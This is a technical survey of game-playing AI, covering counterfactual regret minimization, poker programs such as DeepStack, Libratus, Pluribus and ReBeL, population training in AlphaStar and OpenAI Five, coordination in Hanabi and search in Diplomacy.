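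Becker and Sunberg (2025) state in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* that after T rounds, a player's average regret for any move is guaranteed to be at most Δ√A/√T, where A is the number of moves and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. If both players' average regrets are at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average policy. In this game Δ is 4 and A is 3, so getting the average regret below 0.01 could take 480,000 rounds. Convergence is usually much faster than this worst case. According to Brown and colleagues, top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations of the method built on this rule.

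### Counterfactual regret minimization

A poker hand involves many decisions. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. At each turn a player folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the bet) or raises. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione published counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs regret matching separately at every decision point. A decision point is defined by everything the player can see, which is her own cards, the public cards and the betting so far.

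1. Both players start with random policies.
2. At every decision point, the program computes what each action would earn on average if both players kept to their current policies afterwards.
3. It multiplies these amounts by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play lead to this point, assuming that the player herself does everything she can to get there. This assumption is why the values are called counterfactual.
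4. It adds each action's regret to that action's running total and updates the policy by regret matching.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally returns the average policy.

Suppose a player faces a bet in a situation that the cards and the opponent's play produce with probability 0.1. Calling would earn her 2 chips on average and folding would lose 1. She currently does each half the time, which earns 0.5 on average. The regret of calling rises by 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the regret of folding falls by 0.15. If the regret of calling was zero before, she will now always call in this situation until the opponent's policy adapts.

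Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no larger than the sum of her positive regrets at each decision point. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policies approach an equilibrium as these regrets shrink. Later versions of the algorithm are faster. Monte Carlo CFR samples some of the possible actions instead of going through the whole game each time. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, so a move that did badly early on can be played again as soon as it starts doing well. In the table above, scissors would be reset to 0 after round 2 instead of staying at −2. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2015.

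### Re-solving part of the game during play

The fixed-bet game has just under 10^14 decision points. Two-player no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any amount up to all her chips, has more than 10^160. For years, programs solved a much smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. If the opponent bet 101 dollars, the program might reply as if the bet were 100. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin.

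A program can play more precisely by computing a new, finer policy for the part of the game it has reached. But as Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, the best policy there may depend on parts of the game that the players never reached. For example, suppose player 2 in the scissors variant estimates player 1's policy as 40.1% rock, 40% paper and 19.9% scissors. Paper is the best reply by a tiny margin, so a search that treats the estimate as fixed plays paper every time. Player 1 can then win 2 points a round by playing scissors.

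Two programs, developed independently, handled this in similar ways. Both store an estimate of how much each of the opponent's possible hands was worth to her under the earlier policy. When such a program solves the rest of the game again, it gives the opponent an imaginary choice for each hand. She can take the stored amount and stop, or play on against the new policy. If a pair of kings was worth 3 chips to her and she could win 5 with it against the new policy, she will play on, and the solver has to correct the policy. The new policy therefore cannot become much easier to exploit than the old one, whatever the opponent holds.

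### DeepStack

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that solves the game again every time it has to act. Between decisions it keeps only the public situation, the stored amounts for the opponent's hands and its own range. A range is a probability for each hand a player could hold, given how that player has played so far.

Near the start of a hand, too much of the game is left to solve, so DeepStack looks ahead only to a limited depth and uses a neural network to estimate values beyond that. The network takes the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. CFR changes the policies at each iteration, which changes the ranges, so DeepStack has to call the network again each time. The team trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that it had solved.

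If the network is accurate and CFR runs for long enough, the resulting play is provably close to an equilibrium. To play at human speed, DeepStack also limits the look-ahead to folding, calling, betting all its chips and two or three other bet sizes. The guarantee no longer holds with this limit, but each problem shrinks to about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds.

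In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. It won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Of the 11 players who finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, it beat 10 by a statistically significant margin. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per hand, so the professionals as a group did only somewhat better than that. However, Brown and Sandholm note that the professionals were not specialists in the two-player game.

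Lisý and Bowling's test opponent had beaten earlier no-limit programs by several big blinds per hand, but it lost to DeepStack by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand. A stronger test opponent might still have found weaknesses in DeepStack.

### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played four specialists in two-player no-limit poker in January 2017. The first of its three parts is a "blueprint", a policy computed in advance with Monte Carlo CFR for a simplified copy of the whole game. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds, but it groups the 2.4 billion possible hands in the last round into 1.25 million. From the third round on, Libratus therefore replaces the blueprint with a policy it computes during play for the rest of the hand. If the opponent bets an amount that is missing from the simplified game, Libratus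 solves the rest of the hand again with that bet included.

Overnight, the third part of Libratus picked out bet sizes that the humans had used often in the first round and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It computed equilibrium replies to them and added the replies to the blueprint. It did not model the players' habits in order to exploit them, since a policy that targets an opponent's mistakes can itself be exploited.

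Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus won 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four players. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown says the humans lost even though they received a log at the end of each day of every hand the program had held. He also recalls that Libratus sometimes bet thousands of dollars into a pot of one or two hundred. Professionals had associated such "overbets" with bad players, but have used them much more since.

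Searching during play improved Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, the team's previous champion. Libratus's blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which was within the margin of error, while the full program won by 63. In simplified games, where the team could measure exploitability exactly, solving the last betting round again with the safeguard cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its earlier level. Solving it without the safeguard did even better in one game but made the program much more exploitable in another.

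### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm extended this approach to six players in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. With six players, CFR still guarantees that each player's average regret goes to zero, but the average policies need not approach an equilibrium. An equilibrium would guarantee little in such a game anyway, so they aimed to beat elite professionals instead.

Their program, Pluribus, computes a blueprint and then searches during play. Searching to the end of the hand every time, as Libratus did, takes too much computation with six players, so Pluribus stops earlier. It lets each remaining player choose secretly among four policies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this is like letting player 2 switch to paper if player 1 always plays rock. A lopsided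 policy looks bad in this search, so Pluribus avoids it. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold before playing the one it has, because a bet is convincing only if it could come from many hands.

Computing the blueprint for Pluribus took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about 144 dollars at the cloud prices of the time. It used 12,400 core hours, compared with around 15 million for Libratus, according to Carnegie Mellon University. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds per hand.

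In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand with a standard error of 15. Each margin is only about twice its standard error, so either experiment alone would be fairly weak evidence, but together they are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the humans it faced. Neither experiment tested it against five opponents who had studied it and worked together.

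### Searching over public beliefs

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus all use search to play better, but none of them learns from its own search through self-play the way AlphaZero does. Brown, who had moved to Facebook, and his colleagues built a program called ReBeL that does.

They explain the idea with a game in which each player gets one of 52 cards. Suppose the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using those probabilities and her real card. Both players then use Bayes' rule to update how likely each card is. If a player raises with every ace and half of her kings, for example, a raise makes an ace twice as likely as a king. Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so this version of the game has perfect information. A position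 in it, called a public belief state, consists of the actions so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

The two games are strategically identical if both players know each other's policies. Every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a single value, so a program can learn these values and search with them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains why the network needs both sets of probabilities. The betting history alone does not determine a value, and a network given the player's real card would evaluate a position that the opponent cannot know she is in.

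ReBeL trains by playing against itself. At each public belief state, it runs CFR to a limited depth and uses the value network to estimate values beyond that. It stores the resulting values as training targets, moves to a state at the edge of the search, and repeats the process until the hand ends. DeepStack's network was trained on random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from randomly placed stones. When they trained a network this way without DeepStack's poker-specific simplifications, it learned nothing useful.

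A real opponent's policy is hidden, so ReBeL cannot compute the true public belief state when it plays. It therefore stops CFR at a random iteration and assumes that both players have followed the policy from that iteration. In rock-paper-scissors, it may play rock with certainty in one game, as long as it uses that policy in 40% of games. On average, ReBeL plays close to an equilibrium, given an accurate network and enough iterations.

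Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four players against Libratus, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL. ReBeL won an average of 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69, and took at most five seconds per decision. It used much less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs, though the team still chose its bet sizes by hand.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar route. It grows its tree towards the most relevant positions, as Monte Carlo tree search does, instead of searching to a fixed depth, and runs CFR on the tree as it grows. It keeps DeepStack's method of re-solving with stored values. The same algorithm plays chess and Go strongly. It beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em and the best earlier program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive who mostly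 moves in secret. In a game without hidden information, each player's beliefs put probability 1 on the real position, so chess needs no separate method.

To be this general, the program must handle every possible hidden state at once. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible hands, so ReBeL's network takes 2 × 1,326 probabilities as input and returns a value for each hand. ReBeL used 90 machines with eight graphics cards each to generate its training data, whereas Pluribus had needed one server. Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards, has 270,725 possible hands. Games such as Stratego and dark chess have far too many hidden arrangements to list this way, so they needed other methods.

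### Simultaneous moves

In games where both players move at once, neither sees the other's current move until both have moved. A program that models the players as taking turns gives the second player an unfair advantage, because she can react to a move she should not have seen. Becker and Sunberg adapt AlphaZero to such games. They treat each position as a small payoff table, like the one for rock-paper-scissors, and solve it by regret matching. Both players can see everything again after each move, so the program doesn't need to track probabilities over hidden states.

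A value network supplies the table values that lie beyond the search. Other networks predict the regrets and the average policy, so the solver starts from a good guess, much as AlphaZero's search starts from its priors. The team tested the program on a chase between two vehicles and on a satellite-tracking problem, and search with the learned networks generally beat search without them. The guarantees hold for two-player zero-sum games without chance events when training samples positions from a fixed distribution. The tested program learns from self-play positions instead, so the proofs do not fully apply to it.

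Li and colleagues work on games where the hidden information lasts much longer, such as Phantom Go, in which neither player sees the other's stones. A referee rejects illegal moves and gives the reason, and both players learn which stones a move captures. There are too many possible boards to list, so their program samples some, as determinization does. It then grows a single search tree shared by all the sampled boards and averages the network's evaluations over them. The shared tree makes the program choose one plan for all the boards, which reduces strategy fusion. A second network helps choose boards that fit what the player has observed.

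Against the same opponents, this raised the win rate in 9×9 Phantom Go to 88%, from 59% for an earlier AlphaZero-style program that searched each sampled board separately. In Dark Hex, a hidden-information version of the board game Hex, the rate rose from 68% to 82%. The search still takes its policy from visit counts and doesn't solve for an equilibrium, so these win rates are weak evidence of how the program would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

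## Training against populations of opponents, from 2017

ReBeL tracks a probability for each of the 1,326 hands a poker player can hold, but no program could do the same for everything that might be happening on the hidden part of a video game's map. The programs that reached a professional level at StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019 instead trained a policy on a huge number of games and played from it without tree search. What such a policy learns depends on which opponents it plays in training. Both programs trained against populations, which are collections of policies, mostly frozen copies of earlier versions.

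### Learning while the others learn

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the environment stays the same. A commuter who tries several routes can rely on last month's travel times if traffic is stable, but if the other commuters are learning too, last month's quick route may now be jammed because they also found it. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges no longer apply, because they assume that an action in a given situation always has the same probability of each result.

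Agents that train together can also adapt too closely to each other. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents at laser tag, in which players move around a map and score by hitting each other with a beam. They repeated the training several times with different random numbers, then paired agents from separate runs. On the easiest map, the pair's combined score fell from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the hardest, it fell by 72%. In two other games, where the agents hardly had to react to each other, the scores stayed almost the same.

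Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that plays only its latest version may forget how to beat older ones. The risk is greatest in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, where good play often requires choosing randomly among strategies.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids the cycle by learning a best response to the average of all the opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. In practice, a program keeps frozen copies of its earlier versions and plays each game against one chosen at random. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy approaches an equilibrium.

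Suppose the first policy in rock-paper-scissors is rock. The best response is paper, which makes the average half rock and half paper. Against that average, paper earns 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next policy is paper again. The average is then one third rock and two thirds paper, and paper and scissors both earn 1/3 against it. The average keeps moving towards one third of each move, but slowly. In a large game, a learner that gives every old copy equal weight also wastes many games on opponents it beats almost every time.

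### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues generalized this idea in an algorithm called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start each player's population with one policy, such as random play.
2. Play every combination of policies against each other many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game whose moves are whole policies, called the meta-game, and solve it. The solution gives each player a probability for each policy in the population.
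4. Freeze those probabilities and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from them.
5. Add the new policy to the population and go back to step 2.

The opponents do not learn during step 4, so the environment is stationary and any ordinary reinforcement learning method works. Starting with only rock, PSRO solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds.

| Round | Population | Solution of the meta-game | Best response | Exploitability of the solution |
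|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock always | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper always | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the meta-game's equilibrium puts no weight on rock. That solution is as exploitable as the first one. The population still has to keep rock, because it is needed in round 3.

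The method in step 3 determines how the algorithm behaves. Putting all the weight on the newest policy brings back the cycle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Using the meta-game's equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy some minimum probability, to keep the new policy from specializing too much against one equilibrium. A parallel version of their algorithm cut the losses in laser tag from 34% to 5.5% on the easiest map and from 72% to 15% on the hardest.

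In Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with a six-card deck, PSRO earned more against fixed, weaker opponents than a neural-network version of fictitious play did, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable. This is the trade-off between exploiting an opponent's mistakes and playing safely.

PSRO takes a lot of computing because every round includes an entire reinforcement learning problem. The table also grows quickly. With 100 policies per player, it has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the games needed to fill the table as the step that takes the most computing. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the population must include every policy in the game, although many larger games seem to have equilibria that mix only a few.

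*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium does not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games. The algorithm can still be run on other games, and researchers have since used it for negotiation and built similar meta-games from pricing algorithms.

### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and sees only the area near their own units. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and many strategies beat one rival strategy but lose to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar.

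AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games between players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated policy. It also sometimes received extra rewards for following a sequence of buildings and units from a human game. Without such help, a policy that fights well on the ground would hardly ever discover air units, because its first clumsy attempts to use them would lose games.

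The population, which the team called a league, had three kinds of agent, all of them starting from the imitated policy.

| Agent | Number | Trains against | Restarts from the imitated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Current main agents and all frozen players | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents only, current or earlier | Each time it adds a frozen copy to the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | All frozen players | A quarter of the times it adds a copy |

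The main agents are the ones that eventually play humans. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter's strategy need not be sound, since its purpose is to expose weaknesses for the main agents to fix.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players. The remaining 15% were against exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat. Among the frozen players, they played more often against those they found harder to beat. If a learner beats an opponent with probability x, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where p sets how strongly to favour hard opponents, so it never draws an opponent it always beats. With p = 1 and opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5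 and 0.8, so it plays them in 7%, 36% and 57% of these games.

Training lasted 44 days and used 32 TPUs for each of the 12 agents. The league grew to almost 900 players. To keep matches with humans fair, the team made AlphaStar view the map through a movable camera and limited it to 22 actions per five seconds. An earlier version with looser limits had won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018, though one of them was not playing his usual race.

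The final version played 90 ranked games online under anonymous accounts, 30 with each race. It won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. It placed above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. About 180 players were still above that level, so it was not superhuman. Its opponents had no chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the results do not measure how it would hold up in repeated play.

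### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero" with special abilities, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that used five copies of one network with 159 million weights, one for each hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program made around 20,000 decisions in that time.

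The network started from random weights and used no human games. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO is a policy gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly, and AlphaGo's second training stage used a simpler method of this kind. Winning is a rare signal in such a long game, so the team also rewarded steps such as collecting resources.

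OpenAI Five trained without exploiters. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to handle strategies its latest version no longer used. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and versions with higher scores played more often. Berner and colleagues do not measure how much playing against past versions helped.

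The program trained for 180 days spread over ten months, using up to 1,536 GPUs to update the network. A second run with the final settings took two months, used a fifth as much computing, and produced a program that won over 98% of its games against the first one.

The restricted game used only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let one player control several units. The program followed hand-written rules to choose which items and abilities to buy. It received the game's data directly, including everything visible to its team at once, while a human has to click around the map to see it.

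In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament. On April 13, 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. Two games are weak evidence, but the program then played 7,257 public games over four days and won 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without those its win rate was still 99.0%. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

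### What the population adds

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaStar's league in a smaller setup with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. They measured strength by Elo, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
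| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not given |

Past versions mostly prevented forgetting. Mixing them into self-play added only 21 Elo points, and training against them alone was much worse than plain self-play. The exploiters added 284 points, which on this rating scale, unlike the chess scale, means winning roughly two thirds to three quarters of games. Some of that gain may come from the choice of test opponents, which included 20 league exploiters from the full training run.

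Human data mattered far more. Without exploiters, the agent reached 1,540 Elo with human data but only 149 without it. The league therefore contributed less to AlphaStar's success than its prominence suggests, though it probably made the program harder to exploit.

### Plain self-play with tuned policy gradients

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that researchers gave up on plain self-play too early. They wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability for five games: a version of liar's dice and four hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex. The largest has 27 million decision points. They tested seven algorithms in every game with 50 settings each, then repeated the best five settings with new random seeds, for 7,000 training runs in all.

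PPO and two other general policy gradient methods, all trained by self-play, had the lowest exploitability overall and matched or beat the other algorithms head to head. PSRO did badly in most games. Neural fictitious self-play came close to the policy gradient methods in some games, but a deep-learning version of CFR was not competitive in any.

The methods that did well reward a policy for being random, and Rudolph and colleagues used a larger reward than is usual in single-agent problems. Suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Playing rock then earns 0 on average, paper 0.1 and scissors −0.1, so the best response is to play paper every time, which starts the cycle. Now add a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all moves are equally likely. The policy with the highest payoff plus bonus plays each move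 with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the move's average payoff. With α = 1, that is 33% rock, 37% paper and 30% scissors, which is closer to one third each than the opponent's policy. If the players keep replying to each other this way, the differences shrink until both play the equilibrium. Limiting the size of each update allows a smaller bonus.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy gradient method in self-play gets close to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game modified by a term of this kind. When the original game's equilibrium is not uniform, the modified game's equilibrium differs from it, and the difference shrinks as the term does.

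Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original PSRO and not its dozens of variants, and the algorithms still seemed to be improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. Plain self-play has since worked in a much larger game, Generals.io, where the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained only against its current self. Superhuman play in large games with hidden information therefore does not always require a population, though one may still help in some games.

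The fighting game Street Fighter may be one such case. *Reinforcement Learning* describes tests in which agents that learned separately with PPO levelled off, while those trained with fictitious self-play, PSRO or a league kept improving. The comparison was not quite the same, because each side's agent learned independently, and the league trained for about 700 million steps while PSRO trained for 250 million.

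Populations may also be more useful against unfamiliar opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training agents for a card game with hidden information. One method kept a minimum share of games against fixed opponents that played very differently from the agent. This method did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models) but finished near the bottom of a playoff among the 20 trained agents. According to the paper, agents trained mostly against copies of themselves learn to beat strong players who resemble them, and those are the opponents they met in the playoff.

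## Games with partners and more than two sides, from 2019

Self-play can prepare a program for any opponent in a two-player zero-sum game. But when players can gain by cooperating, a program that has learned one equilibrium can do badly with a partner who follows another. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Hanabi, a card game in which everyone is on the same side, and in Diplomacy, where seven players form and break alliances.

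### Hanabi and cross-play

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each correctly played card is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. On her turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrong plays end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings by convention. Partners might agree, for example, that a hint pointing to a single card means "play it now".

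Agents that train by self-play invent conventions of their own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a strong Hanabi program called SAD 12 times, with different random numbers and slightly different networks. Each agent averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, the average was 2.5. In one pairing, an agent used hints of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took them as an instruction to play its second card.

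"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination explains its remedy, Other-Play, with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, since that earns the most with a copy of itself. But those nine levers are indistinguishable, so two agents trained separately will match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can find independently.

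Other-Play leads an agent to this choice by shuffling the labels of interchangeable things separately for each player during training. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so one player may see as red what the other sees as blue. A convention that gives red hints a special meaning then fails in training, so the agent has to find one that works however the colours are labelled.

| Program | Score with its own copy | Score with other training runs |
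|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task is to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, which encourages the agent to act on the literal meaning of hints. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents, but this did not produce good cross-play.

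Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored almost 21 points with agents from other training runs of the same network design, so playing well with agents trained by the same method did not carry over to playing well with people.

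Other-Play needs someone to specify which things are interchangeable, and it still allows conventions that do not depend on colour names. *Off-belief learning* goes further by making an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, simple policy had produced them, so that at the first level a hint means only what it literally says. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi this first level scored 20.5 with itself and 20.4 in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 24.0 and 17.4. With a bot that imitates human players it scored only 13.1, barely above Other-Play's 12.2, because it misses what people mean by their hints beyond the literal content.

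### Tree search with three or more players

Having more than two players complicates search even when everyone can see the whole board. A position in a two-player zero-sum game has one value, which one side tries to raise and the other tries to lower. With three players it has three values, and the program needs an assumption about how the others will choose. The two standard assumptions are that each player maximizes her own payoff, as in Maxⁿ search, and that all the others cooperate against the searching player, as in Paranoid search.

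Suppose Ann chooses move X or Y, and then Bob picks the outcome. The payoffs are listed in the order Ann, Bob, Cy.

| Ann's move | Bob's first option | Bob's second option |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 5, 1 | 0, 3, 9 |
| Y | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 7 |

Maxⁿ assumes that Bob will take his first option after either move, so it chooses X for Ann, with a predicted payoff of 6. Paranoid search assumes that Bob will minimize Ann's payoff, so it chooses Y, with a predicted payoff of 2. If Bob's second option after X also paid him 5, Maxⁿ could not determine whether Ann would get 6 or 0.

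Paranoid search turns the game into a two-player zero-sum one, so the program can use alpha-beta pruning and look further ahead. But its play may be far too cautious. Maxⁿ loses alpha-beta pruning, and neither search gives the guarantee that minimax gives in two-player games. Best-reply search is a compromise that lets only the opponent with the strongest counter-move reply between the searching player's turns.

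Cohen-Solal compared these searches in 2026 on eight games for three or four players, with ten seconds per move. A win counted 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. All the opponents used Maxⁿ. In a three-player game without draws, an equally strong player should win a third of the time and so average about −0.33. Over the eight games, Maxⁿ, Paranoid and an improved best-reply search all scored close to that. A version of Maxⁿ that repeatedly extends the best line found so far, then plays the move it selected most often, scored −0.16 and was best or tied for best in seven of the eight games.

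Results varied widely around these averages from game to game. Paranoid search was the best in Blokus, where players compete for space on a board, but scored −0.81 in a four-player version of Othello, where Maxⁿ scored −0.48. Monte Carlo tree search did worst overall, though with random playouts it was the strongest in a game whose learned evaluation function seemed poor. Every opponent in these tests was maximizing its own payoff, so the results provide little evidence about play against opponents who hold grudges or form alliances.

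Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker without a model of their habits, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Diplomacy offers many.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, everyone writes orders for all their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, including one that belongs to another player, and players rarely get far without such help. If a game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all players' squares. Scores always add up to 1, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn. Researchers began with "no-press" Diplomacy, which has no messages.

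In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so a network proposes a short list for each player. DORA uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders, and a second network estimates the value of the resulting position. DORA also tries small changes to the listed orders and adds those that do better. Both networks then learn from the results.

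In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. (An opponent trained specifically to exploit it still won over 85% of games, so it was far from an equilibrium.)

In the seven-player game, the team put one program among six copies of another. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, the main comparison, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

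| One player | Six others | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

Each kind of program does badly among players of the other kind, and even agents from separate runs of the same method coordinate poorly. A likely reason is that a support order works only if it matches the other player's move exactly. If DORA's convention is for two neighbours to attack a third from the north, and everyone else's is to attack from the south, its support is wasted. Many such conventions are equilibria, and self-play need not settle on the one that people use.

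### Searching close to human play

Copying people is an obvious alternative, but programs that only imitate are usually weaker than the players they learn from. Starting self-play from a human-like policy helps, yet the policy drifts away from human play as training continues. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead keep the human policy in the calculation throughout. In the form used for later Diplomacy programs, their method, piKL, works as follows:

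1. Train a network on human games to predict what people do. Its prediction is the anchor policy τ.
2. Change each player's payoff from u to u − λ·D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all actions a, where π is the player's policy. It is 0 if π equals τ and grows as π moves towards actions that people rarely choose.
3. Compute Q(a), the average payoff of each action against the other players' current policies.
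4. Find each player's best reply under the changed payoff, which gives action a a probability proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ).
5. Average this reply into the player's policy, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

The number λ sets how closely the policy follows human play. Suppose a player has three actions, and people almost never choose the most profitable one.

| Action | Payoff Q | Human probability | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
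|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| B | 0.6 | 19.9% | 21.5% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |

With λ = 0.1, the policy shifts towards B, which is better than A and still familiar, and hardly touches C.

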